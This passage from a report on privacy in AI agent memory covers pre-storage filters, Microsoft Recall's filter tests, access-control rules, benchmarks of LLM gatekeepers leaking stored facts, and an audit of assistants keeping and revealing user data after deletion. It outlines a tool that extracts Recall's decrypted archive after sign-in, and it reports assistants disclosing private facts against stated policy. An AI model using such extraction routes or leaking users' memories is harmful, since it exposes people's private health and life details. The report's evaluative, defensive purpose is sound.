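The main test used conversations, half in Chinese and half in English, written around 40 invented users and containing nearly 30,000 private items. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real private items the detector finds. Their best MemPrivacy detector scored 85.97 out of 100, compared with 78.41 for the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 35.50 for OpenAI's Privacy Filter. OpenAI's filter scored low partly because its eight categories don't match the finer types in the test and it did worse on Chinese. On a second set of conversations, which had far fewer private items and was closer to ordinary use, the best MemPrivacy detector scored 94.48 and OpenAI's filter 85.27.

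These scores can't be converted directly into a miss rate, because the scoring gives partial credit for the text, the level and the type. Labeling a diagnosis with the wrong type lowers the score even though the device still hides the diagnosis. If the detector finds only half of an address, it gets some credit even though the other half goes to the cloud.

#### What it costs in usefulness

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on memory by asking three existing memory systems 615 questions about the invented users. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. They compared typed placeholders with untyped placeholders, such as `<Mask_1>`, and with permanent masking, which replaces each private phrase with asterisks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

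| Memory system | No protection | Permanent masking | Untyped placeholders | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.37 | 38.70 | 58.70 | 64.07 |
| Mem0 | 68.62 | 26.75 | 63.90 | 67.89 |
| Memobase | 38.62 | 21.63 | 33.90 | 37.89 |

Typed placeholders reduce scores only slightly, by at most 1.3 percentage points on this test and 1.6 on the other set of conversations. Chen and colleagues emphasise the type labels, which add four or five points in the table. Replacing asterisks with numbered placeholders adds more, between 12 and 37 points. Many of the questions concerned private facts, and a system can't answer with a fact it has permanently masked. Most of MemPrivacy's advantage over masking therefore comes from keeping the information.

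The result also depends on the detector. When GPT-5.2 replaced the specially trained detection model, Mem0's score with typed placeholders fell from 67.89 to 32.21, not far above the score for permanent masking.

#### Where the private values end up

MemPrivacy filters out the diagnosis before it reaches the cloud but stores it in a database on the device, so under the strict definition the agent has still recorded it. The filter helps if the main worry is a breach at the cloud company or access by its staff, but it doesn't protect the diagnosis from a partner who picks up the user's phone.

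The published procedure also restores the original text automatically, replacing every placeholder in a reply without checking who will read it. If the reply is a draft e-mail to the user's manager, the device will put "mild depression" back into the draft. Access control at retrieval would have to prevent that leak.

The paper's procedure also conflicts with its policies, which forbid storing passwords and verification codes anywhere. The procedure saves every phrase it replaces, including those at level 4, to the local database. A designer who adopted MemPrivacy could fix this by deleting level 4 values as soon as the task is done.

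### Inspecting in order to reject

All these methods except an off switch have to process sensitive material to keep it out of storage. PlaceAvoider needs a photograph of the bathroom to recognize that the camera is there. The robot has to turn Marta's words into text and classify them as health information before it can drop her diagnosis. Without a filter, it would have processed her words less, unless someone had asked about her.

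A good filter is also a good detector of secrets, which can help a thief. MemPrivacy's local database, for example, holds the user's private facts in one place, already sorted by type and seriousness. Without it, a thief would have to read through months of conversation to compile such a list.

Filtering still helps. Marta has much less to fear from a program that examines her words for two seconds and discards them than from one that keeps them for years. But the benefit depends on where the program inspects her words and how long they stay available.

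If the filter runs on a company's server, the company receives the diagnosis before the filter can reject it and may keep a copy in its logs. A filter on the device doesn't send the diagnosis to anyone new. Darkly also runs the inspecting software under a separate account, so that other programs on the device can't read its data. Both designs depend on the device being secure, because an intruder who controls the operating system can read whatever the filter reads.

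Inspecting messages on the device also requires a model small enough to run there. The MemPrivacy detectors have between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading models. The largest took about two seconds per message on the main test and under half a second on the lighter conversations. However, Chen and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre processor, so a phone or household robot will be slower.

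The filter's speed matters because the buffer has to hold the material until the filter finishes. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 33 seconds per message, and a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering took 96. With a detector that slow, a robot's buffer would always hold a minute or two of household conversation.

A very short buffer has a drawback too, because it gives the filter less context. If Marta's friend replies "I've had it since I was twelve", the filter needs the previous sentence to identify "it" as epilepsy. Memobase instead collects conversation in a buffer until the buffer reaches a set size, the user goes quiet or the session ends, and only then writes to long-term memory. A filter at that point would have the whole conversation, but the unedited text would stay on the system for as long as the visit lasted.

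A buffer of perhaps half a minute seems a reasonable compromise for the kitchen. Someone who stole the robot during dinner would get thirty seconds of talk instead of the whole evening. A short buffer does not protect against an intruder who taps the microphone for months and copies the audio as it comes in.

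## How often does filtering before storage fail?

Companies that release filters usually report their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. Filters are less accurate outside those benchmarks, and their failures follow a fairly regular pattern. They catch most card numbers and e-mail addresses that appear in a standard format with a label beside them, but fewer when the label is missing. Many don't look for remarks about health or family life.

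### Microsoft Recall's filter

Microsoft Recall, the Windows feature that saves snapshots of the screen, has a "Filter sensitive information" setting. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, the setting is on by default, runs on the user's computer, and stops Recall from saving a snapshot when it detects potentially sensitive information. The filter uses the same classification engine as Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software for organisations. In its general description of Recall, Microsoft makes the weaker claim that the filter "helps reduce" the passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers that Recall stores.

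Microsoft also publishes a list of what the filter looks for. Nearly all of its more than a hundred entries are official or financial numbers, such as an Argentine identity number or a Hungarian VAT number, and most of the others are passwords and access keys. The list includes patient numbers from Britain's National Health Service, but has no entry for diagnoses, medicines or pregnancy.

The journalist Avram Piltch published two hands-on tests of the filter, *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* (Tom's Hardware, December 2024) and *Tested* (The Register, August 2025). The table lists the most telling cases.

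| On the screen | Year | What Recall saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment pages of two online shops | 2024 | A blank form, or only the pages before and after |
| Notepad file with a login and a card number beside the words "Capital One Visa" | 2024 | Everything |
| PDF loan form with a name, birth date and Social Security number | 2024 | Everything |
| Home-made web form saying "enter your credit card number below" | 2024 | Everything |
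| Home-made card form with "CC:" before the number | 2025 | Nothing |
| The card form without phrases such as "Enter payment info" | 2025 | Everything |
| Text file of logins with the words "username" and "password" | 2025 | Nothing |
| Text file of logins without those words | 2025 | Everything |
| Social Security number after "My SS#:" | 2025 | The first three digits |
| Social Security number after "Soc:" | 2025 | All the digits |
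| Photo of a passport | 2025 | Nothing |
| The passport photo, partly covered by another window | 2025 | The visible part |

Labels explain much of this. Microsoft explains in its Purview training material that this type of detector matches a pattern, then uses nearby keywords and checksums as supporting evidence. A list of passwords has no pattern, so without the word "password" the software has almost no evidence to identify it, although a person who opened the file would recognise it at once.

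Labels don't explain every failure, because in 2024 the filter also failed on a form that asked for a card number in plain words. Piltch had mostly used invented details, and an invented card number can fail the checksum, but he got the same results when he repeated the 2024 test with one of his own cards. Recall may have saved three digits of the Social Security number because it took its snapshot while Piltch was typing, before there was a complete number on the screen to detect.

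The filter also depends on what Microsoft put on its list. When Piltch logged in to his bank, Recall left out the page with his account and routing numbers but saved the pages with his balance and recent deposits.

One journalist ran these small tests on about twenty screens, and he designed several of them to find failures. The tests show what kinds of mistake the filter makes, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate. They also don't establish whether the filter has improved, because the home-made card form it rejected in 2025 was worded differently from the similar one it saved in 2024. Microsoft declined to comment on the second test. There seems to be no published retest of the filter from 2026. OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026) summarises an April 2026 finding, but that finding concerns ways to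 extract snapshots Recall has already stored, not the filter.

### Identifiers in text

Researchers have measured text detectors on far more examples. The two figures that matter are the catch rate, which is the share of sensitive items that a detector flags, and precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers call the catch rate "recall", but this report avoids that term because it is easily confused with Microsoft's product Recall.

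OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a useful test case because it is partly intended for cleaning text before storage. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports a catch rate of 98% and a precision of 94% on a large set of synthetic texts in six languages. OpenAI also ran a harder test of its own, using three kinds of short English examples, with about 1,200 of each. In the first kind, a label came before the private item, as in "This is my home landline number", followed by the digits. In the second, the label came after the item, and the third contained only the item. The table shows catch rates in per cent.

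| Type of item | Label before | Label after | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 100.0 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Account number | 100.0 | 91.6 | 79.7 |
| Phone number | 91.9 | 57.4 | 31.8 |
| Password or other secret | 70.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
| Address | 41.4 | 36.8 | 21.4 |
| All eight categories | 86.3 | 70.5 | 58.4 |

A filter can recognize an e-mail address by its format, so the label makes little difference. Without a label, a phone number is just a string of digits, and the catch rate falls by almost two thirds. In conversation, a number is often separated from its label. The robot's owner might ask a guest for a phone number and talk about something else while the guest looks for it, and then the guest reads out only the ten digits.

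OpenAI also tested items that a speaker had introduced by a code word. In one example, a user explains that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter caught fewer of these items as the gap between the explanation and the item grew. A robot with a thirty-second buffer would do worse, because it would often have overwritten the explanation before the user gave the number.

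The detector scored lower in outside evaluations than on OpenAI's main benchmark. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. On synthetic personal data similar to OpenAI's, it caught 85% of the items, and 86% of its flags were correct. On synthetic medical consultations, it caught 82%, but only 32% of its flags were correct. On English financial documents, it caught 49%, because it found formatted account numbers but missed details written in ordinary sentences, such as an employer's name or a benefit.

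Scoring rules account for part of this drop. Uppala counted a flag as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the right characters. In the medical set, the answer key also counts only information about the person asking the question, according to OpenAI's model card, so flagging the name of the patient's sister is scored as a mistake. For a home robot, the same flag would be a success, since the sister is in much the same position as Marta.

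Presidio, an older open-source toolkit from Microsoft that combines fixed patterns with a language-processing model, did worse, with an F1 score of 0.27 out of 1 on the medical set compared with 0.46 for Privacy Filter. Uppala's results by type of information are consistent with the findings on labels. Privacy Filter averaged 0.78 for e-mail addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names, which vary much more between cultures.

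The answer keys used to score detectors can be unreliable. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two benchmarks using written definitions of each category. One of the original keys had marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Scoring the same detector output against the new keys changed some catch rates by as much as 69 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two products tested on different benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

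### Health remarks and life events

An identifier is either in the buffer or not, even if software fails to recognise it. But people can disagree about whether a remark about someone's life is sensitive, and no pattern or checksum can resolve that disagreement.

Many filters don't remove information about health, religion or sexuality. None of the eight categories in OpenAI's Privacy Filter covers these subjects. OpenAI trained it mainly to find details that identify a person, so it might remove Marta's name from a note and leave the mention of her epilepsy. That would help if the note were shared outside the household, but anyone who knows the family and reads the note in the owner's memory store could probably work out who the guest was.

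The Register raised the same problem with Recall, whose filter can't exclude web pages about a user's medical history or personal life. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the browser company Brave, told the outlet that an abusive partner could learn from the snapshots that someone had visited websites offering support or a way to escape. The filter would miss these pages because they contain none of the numbers on Microsoft's list. Brave solved this by presenting every browser tab to Windows as private, since Recall doesn't save private browsing. This requires no judgement about content, but it also keeps all of the user's ordinary browsing out of the archive.

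Language models can detect much more of this material. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Their high-sensitivity group contains health, allergies, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics, union membership and criminal offences, along with dates of birth. The catch rates for that group were:

- Presidio, 7%;
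- GLiNER, an open detector that accepts new categories by name, 42%;
- OpenAI's Privacy Filter, 57%;
- GPT-4.1, 74%;
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, 77%.

Much of Privacy Filter's 57% came from its broad labels for ID and account numbers, and it still had trouble with categories such as religion. The two general language models did better on the high-sensitivity group than on names or phone numbers. Vats and colleagues suspect that the synthetic text made this group easier, because generated records tend to state a religion or a diagnosis outright, as in "Allergy to penicillin". The reply "I've had it since I was twelve", from someone who has just heard about Marta's epilepsy, would be much harder to detect.

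Newer models would probably catch more than these two did, but the strongest ones run on a company's servers, so those servers would receive every remark before the filter could reject it.

In the same study, two people judged how sensitive each item was in a sample of the records. They agreed 90.5% of the time, but since most items were easy, much of that agreement could have been chance. They scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But people hardly ever disagreed with the answer key on whether an item was a name or a phone number. If two people can't agree on what is highly sensitive, whether a filter has made an error will sometimes depend on who is judging.

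### Speech and screens

A robot's filter usually works on a transcript, so speech recognition errors can make it fail. *MARIMBA* (Amadori, 2026) measured this effect by running one detector on both perfect and machine transcripts of the same recordings. The 200 short clips were in Brazilian Portuguese, spoken by synthetic voices, and half contained a private item. On the perfect transcripts, the detector made no mistakes. On the machine transcripts, it caught 85% of the private items and flagged 3 of the 100 harmless clips.

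Nearly all the misses were in numbers, because the speech recogniser often misheard a digit. The detector still found every e-mail and street address and 95% of the names, but only 70% of the phone numbers and 60% of the taxpayer numbers. In written text, by contrast, numbers are easy to find because they have a fixed format. Storing a misheard number may do little harm, but a raw log that includes the audio still contains the correct number. With a better recogniser, the same detector's F1 score rose from 0.904 to 0.975, so better speech recognition should solve some of this problem.

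None of those clips had a kettle boiling in the background or two people talking at once. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that has to remove private details from speech as it arrives. Its speech recognition had a word error rate of 24% on one difficult dataset, or roughly one error for every four words. One of the detectors caught 59% or 67% of the items it was meant to find, depending on the scoring method, and its precision was 62% or 69%. The study used mostly default settings and aimed only to establish a reasonable lower bound, so a carefully tuned product should do better. But these results come from conditions closer to a robot's than the figures for clean text do.

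For images, *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) provides the closest measurement to Recall's task. It uses 44,865 synthetic pictures of shopping websites, with the personal data in each one marked. A common approach, which reads the text out of a picture and then runs a text detector, scored 0.357 out of 1 on a standard measure of how accurately software locates items in an image. A model trained directly on the pictures scored 0.753 and needed only 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. Zhao also included half-completed forms, so that a model can learn to hide a field before the user has finished typing. Recall's filter may have missed "My SS#:" because the entry was incomplete in this way. Shopping pages are among the easier cases, though. Recall already handled Piltch's shop checkouts well, and images from a kitchen camera are less orderly.

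### Why most of what a good filter drops is harmless

All these tests contain a far higher share of sensitive material than ordinary life does. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a Russian-language benchmark in which 79% of the examples include personal data. A calculation with assumed numbers shows that this share greatly affects how a filter performs in a home.

Suppose a home robot records 5,000 segments of speech a day, about one every 12 seconds over 16 hours, and 1% of them are sensitive. Suppose its filter catches 99% of the sensitive segments and wrongly drops 2% of the rest. Nobody has measured these rates in a real household, and the 99% catch rate is higher than almost any figure above.

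1. Of the 5,000 segments, 50 are sensitive and 4,950 are harmless.
2. The filter catches 99% of the 50, which is 49.5 a day. It misses the other half a segment a day, or about 183 a year.
3. It also drops 2% of the 4,950, which is 99 harmless segments a day.
4. In total it drops 148.5 segments a day. Since 99 of them are harmless, two thirds of what the filter drops didn't need dropping.

This happens even though the filter is right at least 98% of the time on each kind of segment. There are 99 harmless segments for every sensitive one, so the small percentage of harmless segments it misclassifies outnumbers the sensitive segments it identifies correctly. In the next table, the filter's accuracy on each kind of segment is the same in every row, and only the share of sensitive segments changes.

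| Share of segments that are sensitive | Sensitive segments dropped per day | Harmless segments dropped per day | Harmless share of everything dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, as in the Russian benchmark | 3,910.5 | 21 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 99 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 95% |

A developer who tested this filter only on the benchmark would report a precision of 99.5%, but in a house where one segment in a thousand is sensitive, its precision would be about 5%.

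The robot would do worse at Amadori's rates for speech. If it caught 85% of sensitive segments and wrongly dropped 3% of harmless ones, it would miss 7.5 sensitive segments a day, or more than 2,700 a year, and drop about 149 harmless ones a day. The 3% rate is based on three false alarms in 100 clips, a very small sample, so the number of harmless segments dropped could easily be half or twice as high.

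A designer can set the filter to drop fewer harmless segments, but it will then miss more sensitive ones. Hsu and Berlin set their detectors this way using 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, allowing false alarms for each type of identifier in at most 0.1% of conversations. At that rate, the robot would lose about five harmless segments a day for each type of identifier, which could add up to about sixty with twelve types. On one benchmark, their own detector caught 98% of the card numbers at this setting, while a detector from NVIDIA caught 69% and one from Fastino caught 57%. Hsu and Berlin had trained their detector on the same definitions they used to score it, which gave it an advantage, but it also came first under the benchmark's original labels.

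Wrongly discarding information matters more when no other copy exists. *ASIRF* (2026), a study of software that redacts documents, treats a missed sensitive value as a severe failure and a false alarm as a mild one. That makes sense for an office that redacts a copy and keeps the original, but a robot that filters before storage can't recover what it discards by mistake.

Losing 99 of 4,950 segments would reduce the robot's usefulness by more than the 2% figure suggests, because the filter doesn't make its mistakes at random. It drops harmless segments that resemble sensitive ones, such as a parcel's tracking number, the dog's medicine or the date of a dental appointment. Nobody will look up most household talk, but names, numbers and dates are what people most often need the robot to remember.

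### What a leaky filter still removes

Defenders of filtering can argue that, even with these error rates, a filter greatly reduces the amount of sensitive information a robot stores. Without a filter, the robot in the first calculation would store 50 sensitive segments a day, or 18,250 a year. With the filter, it stores about 183 a year. Even with Amadori's rates for speech, it would store about 2,700, or 15% as many as without a filter. A thief, a court or a curious employee of the manufacturer can find only what the robot has stored, and access controls can protect whatever gets past the filter.

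This reply is strong when the harm grows with the amount stored. Someone who steals memory stores for card numbers earns less from each store if the filter has removed most of the numbers, and may decide the theft isn't worth the trouble. Filters also work best on written card numbers. OpenAI makes a modest version of the argument in its model card, where it describes Privacy Filter as an aid to storing less data and one of several layers of protection, and warns against relying on it too heavily. A household that believes the robot forgets anything private may speak more freely near it, which would raise the number of sensitive segments and offset some of the filter's benefit.

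The reply is weaker when the same fact comes up repeatedly. If people mention Marta's epilepsy in the kitchen ten times in a year, and the filter's chance of catching each mention is independent of the others, a 99% catch rate leaves about a 10% probability that at least one mention is stored. An 85% catch rate leaves about an 80% probability. In practice the chances are correlated, because a filter that recognises the word "epilepsy" once will usually recognise it again, while one that doesn't recognise the family's phrase "her turns" may miss it every time. Either way, a single stored mention is enough for the robot to disclose Marta's epilepsy to a relative who asks what is wrong with her.

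## How does access control at retrieval work, and where does it leak?

Once the robot has stored Marta's diagnosis, her privacy depends on the rules for releasing it. Suppose a relative asks the robot what is wrong with her. Encryption can keep the memory store unreadable until an authorised person signs in. Software can then limit the search to records that the people present may see, and check what the request is for. A language model can check whether each retrieved item fits the task. The robot can also ask the owner before it answers.

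### Encryption and sign-in

Microsoft redesigned Recall after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed in 2024 that the first version kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the new version encrypts every snapshot with its own key. Only code inside an enclave, a sealed-off area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read, can use the keys. The user opens the archive with a face or fingerprint scan, or a PIN if the scanner breaks, and has to sign in again after a time limit. Other people with accounts on the same computer can't decrypt the snapshots.

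All this should stop a thief who takes the laptop, but it does less against malicious software already running under the owner's account. In 2026, Hagenah released a second tool that, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, could extract the full contents of the rebuilt archive. Hagenah called the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid". The tool collected the material after the user had signed in and Recall had decrypted it for display, so it didn't have to attack either of them.

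Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft closed the case on 3 April after deciding that Recall was working as designed. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said that the tool's behaviour was not "a bypass of a security boundary". The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a program running under a user's account should count as the user. Windows largely treats such a program as the user, and PC Gamer suggested that a full fix would probably mean rebuilding the foundations of the operating system.

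Microsoft's position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with what the company told users in 2024, that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a sign-in. Hagenah said the tool did exactly that kind of riding along, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Recall tool is back and still has major security concerns*. The time limit may shorten such an attack, but one sign-in can be enough for it to succeed.

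A home robot has the same weakness, since it must decrypt a record to answer a question about it. A malicious app on the owner's phone could then read whatever the robot sends there. Encryption also can't stop the agent from putting a diagnosis in a message to the wrong person after an authorized user has signed in.

### Separation between people

Systems usually keep people's records apart by labeling each record with a user and searching only that user's records. Liu (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Context* that this is too crude, because one user belongs to several audiences. The owner may tell the robot one thing in private and another in front of the family, and both records carry the same label.

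Liu's alternative is to label each record with everyone who was present when the agent made it. The agent may use a record only if everyone present now was also present then. The rule is V ⊆ A, where V is the set of current viewers and A is the record's original audience.

Suppose the owner, Marta and her friend were in the kitchen when Marta mentioned her epilepsy. The rule works out as follows.

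| Who is present now | Does the robot use the record? |
|---|---|
| Marta and the owner | Yes |
| The owner alone | Yes |
| The owner and a relative | No |
| The owner and a paramedic | No |
| The owner and someone the robot can't identify | No |

When the software isn't sure who is present, it acts as if anyone might be and uses only public records. The rule also means that if a visitor plants a false or malicious note in memory, only people who were there at the time can receive it later.

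In Liu's test of 79 synthetic scenarios, the software kept every forbidden record from the model and let the permitted records through. This shows that the software applied the rule correctly, including in 16 scenarios where the audience was unclear. Liu notes that the absence of forbidden records follows from the rule itself, so it isn't a measured success rate against attackers.

When someone looks up a person or thing directly, Liu's software gives the same "not found" reply whether the record is forbidden or doesn't exist. If the robot in the kitchen told the relative "I can't discuss Marta's health", the relative would learn that there was something to discuss. Summaries are harder to handle, because a summary of the owner's friends may combine remarks made to different audiences. The software withholds such summaries from everyone except the owner.

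This rule counts the robot's owner as part of every audience, so it doesn't protect Marta from them. It also keeps the diagnosis from the paramedic, who wasn't at the table. Liu accepts this overblocking because loosening the rule would require judging what each record contains, which would bring back the risk of leaks. The rule has no emergency exception unless a designer adds one.

### Who is asking, and for what

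Rules that check purpose, such as Goel and colleagues' recall rules, can allow such exceptions. However, an item can fit the request and still be something the requester shouldn't see.

*PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users at once, counts these errors separately. When someone saw a fact they shouldn't have, it was more often one that was appropriate to the task. Suppose the relative is planning a dinner and asks which guests don't drink. Marta doesn't drink because she takes epilepsy medicine. That reason is relevant to the menu, but she never told the relative about it. The robot therefore has to check both the purpose of the request and the person making it.

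An agent may also lack the facts it needs for the check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concerns actions that look harmless to an agent because it doesn't have the information that makes them wrong, such as a limit on who may receive a file. The paper describes a separate checker, Sentinel, that had complete information about each situation. Its alarms were nearly always correct, but it still missed some violations. A home robot will have much less information than Sentinel did. For instance, it may be missing the fact that the owner's colleague is married to Marta's manager.

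### A language model as gatekeeper

Many decisions about release depend on unwritten social conventions, so designers often leave them to a language model. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models make these decisions. The team invented ten people with an average of 147 stored facts each, covering health, money, legal trouble, relationships and other subjects. The model received all of a person's facts along with a request, such as writing to a landlord about a lease. On average, about seven of the facts belonged in a given message and 84 did not. The rest were debatable, and the team didn't count them.

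The team measured violation rate and completeness. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five drafts of each message. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
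| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. In one serious error, a model gave a company's benefits office the case number of an employee's divorce, and in another, it told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. More often, the model picked the right subject but included too much detail. For example, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial details it needed, along with others it didn't need.

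These rates can look alarming partly because they accumulate over many messages. If each message had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly revealing a particular fact, the chance after 40 messages would be about 4% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). GPT-5's violation rate rose faster, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, probably because some tasks invited more disclosure than others. It reached 25.1% when the model wrote five drafts of each message, because different drafts revealed different facts. An assistant that writes for its owner every day will soon send more messages than the model wrote in this test.

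Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy. Stricter instructions reduced violations but also made the model leave out more of the necessary facts. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better, with little loss of completeness.

The exact figures call for caution. GPT-5 produced the answer key, although the team kept only the labels that stayed the same when it played three people with different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the stored facts make sense only alongside others, and that a large part of the public dataset has no labels. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The test also gave them every stored fact at once. An agent that retrieved only a few relevant records would have fewer chances to make a mistake, and in a related experiment, violations rose as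 the team added irrelevant facts to the memory.

Designers can improve this layer. Microsoft tested its PrivacyChecker with OpenAI's o3 model while the agent used real e-mail and note-taking tools. The leak rate fell from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three, so longer chains of actions are still a problem. Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model wrongly revealed about 26% of the CIMemories facts after 48 tasks, and a new training method kept that figure below 5%.

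Later training can also undo the improvement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for a harmless goal, such as being more helpful, can make it worse at deciding which memories to share. One example is a model that brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the robot's privacy again after every model update, even one unrelated to privacy.

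Releasing a reduced version of a fact is also hard. The owner might allow the robot to tell people that Marta has "a health condition" and nothing more. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), all eleven models tested broke limits of this kind, in about 10% of the cases where they could have. They did so most often when the task called for the restricted information. In most of these failures, the model gave away the meaning without using the forbidden words, as the robot would if it mentioned that Marta carries medicine for seizures. A check for the exact words missed more than 80% of the violations, so a designer who relies on such a check will think the robot leaks far less than it does.

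### Asking the user

The robot can also ask the owner before it releases a sensitive item, and some experimental memory systems include such a consent gate. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, who audited commercial assistants, recommend scaling the check to the risk. An ordinary preference would need no approval, while a medical record might require a password or PIN.

People seem to like being asked before an agent shares their information. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) cites a study of robot-assisted coaching in which people rated the robot as more trustworthy, and its behaviour as more appropriate, when it asked for the user's approval before telling a human coach something.

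If a household robot asks its owner aloud, "May I tell your mother about Marta's epilepsy?", the mother may overhear, so the robot would have to send the question to the owner's phone. If the robot asks ten times a day, the owner will probably start approving requests without reading them. An unconscious owner can't approve anything, so emergencies need a rule agreed in advance. The owner can also approve the release of Marta's diagnosis without Marta's consent.

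### Who is within earshot

Everyone in the room can hear a robot's spoken answer, whereas a chat assistant's answer appears on one person's screen. The robot therefore has to check who can hear before it answers, even when the person asking is entitled to the information.

Nilgar and colleagues built a robot that takes this into account. Forty volunteers each had a short Japanese lesson from a small robot with a screen on its front. Partway through, another person came in and sat about two metres away, apparently writing. The robot then made the same two rude remarks to every learner, about their pronunciation and handwriting. It said them aloud to half of the volunteers. For the other half, it turned its head to look for the visitor, rotated its body and screen away from the visitor, told the learner to look at the screen, and showed the remarks there.

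On a seven-point scale, learners rated the robot that turned away 5.84 on average for awareness of privacy, compared with 3.36 for the one that spoke. It also scored higher for social competence, 4.85 to 3.53. Learners with the robot that turned away reported less embarrassment on average, 2.75 compared with 3.85, but with only 20 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Some learners found the remarks themselves rude, and others felt awkward just because somebody was watching them work.

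Nilgar and colleagues measured what learners thought of the robot, but not how much the visitor could read or hear. They assigned people to the two groups alternately, not at random. Only 12 of the 20 learners in the discreet group believed the robot had noticed the visitor, so the others may have thought it turned for another reason.

The robot's task was also easy because its one visitor sat in a fixed seat in front of the camera. In a house, the relative might be on the stairs or in the next room with the door open. Showing private answers on a screen by default would keep people the robot can't see from overhearing them, but it would be inconvenient for an owner with wet hands or poor sight.

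### What five commercial assistants kept and released

Users of commercial assistants can't inspect most of these controls. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested them from the outside. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, from diet and employment to surgery dates and suicidal thoughts. They made the details unusual so that an assistant was unlikely to guess them.

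The invented users mentioned these details while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting an e-mail or planning a budget, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but left the assistants' lasting memory on. To look for the details, they read the list of memories that the assistant shows its user, asked for a general summary, and asked about each attribute separately. The audit took about 3,800 sessions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 99% of a sample of 500.

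| Assistant | Attributes stored (%) | Shown in the visible memory (%) | Recovered by separate questions (%) | Answers revealing an attribute after full deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 39.8 | 71.1 | 17.8 |
| Replika | 59.0 | 38.6 | 48.2 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 0 | 34.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 0 | 30.1 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

The first column counts an attribute if any of the three methods found it. Replika's total is calculated from the average Jarin and colleagues report, and the figures for separate questions from the gaps they report between methods. On average, the separate questions recovered 21 percentage points more than the visible memory showed. Claude's two figures are equal, but they don't cover the same attributes. Five of the 26 attributes it had stored turned up only when the researchers asked questions.

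#### What providers say they avoid

All five assistants had memory turned on by default. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it was steering the assistant away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. In the audit, ChatGPT kept 91% of the health attributes and all the sensitive life events and harmful habits without being asked. OpenAI may have changed its approach since 2024, but a user relying on that statement would be wrong about what ChatGPT keeps. Replika's policy largely leaves it to users not to share personal information, and several of the companies' policies give no clear retention period.

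The assistants were more careful with official numbers. No Social Security, passport or phone number appeared in any visible memory after ordinary conversations, and Claude stored no identifiers. Recall's content filter is likewise strict about numbers and lax about life events. But the assistants' protection broke down easily when users pasted in a document that happened to contain words such as "remember". Claude then kept half of the identifiers, and Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1%.

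#### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed something. ChatGPT revealed the most on direct questions, answering 26.7% correctly after the ordinary conversations, and the surviving details included medical history and drug use. Gemini revealed nothing in that test but revealed some information in others. Its option for deleting memories wasn't available, so the researchers could only follow its instructions for deleting the activity history.

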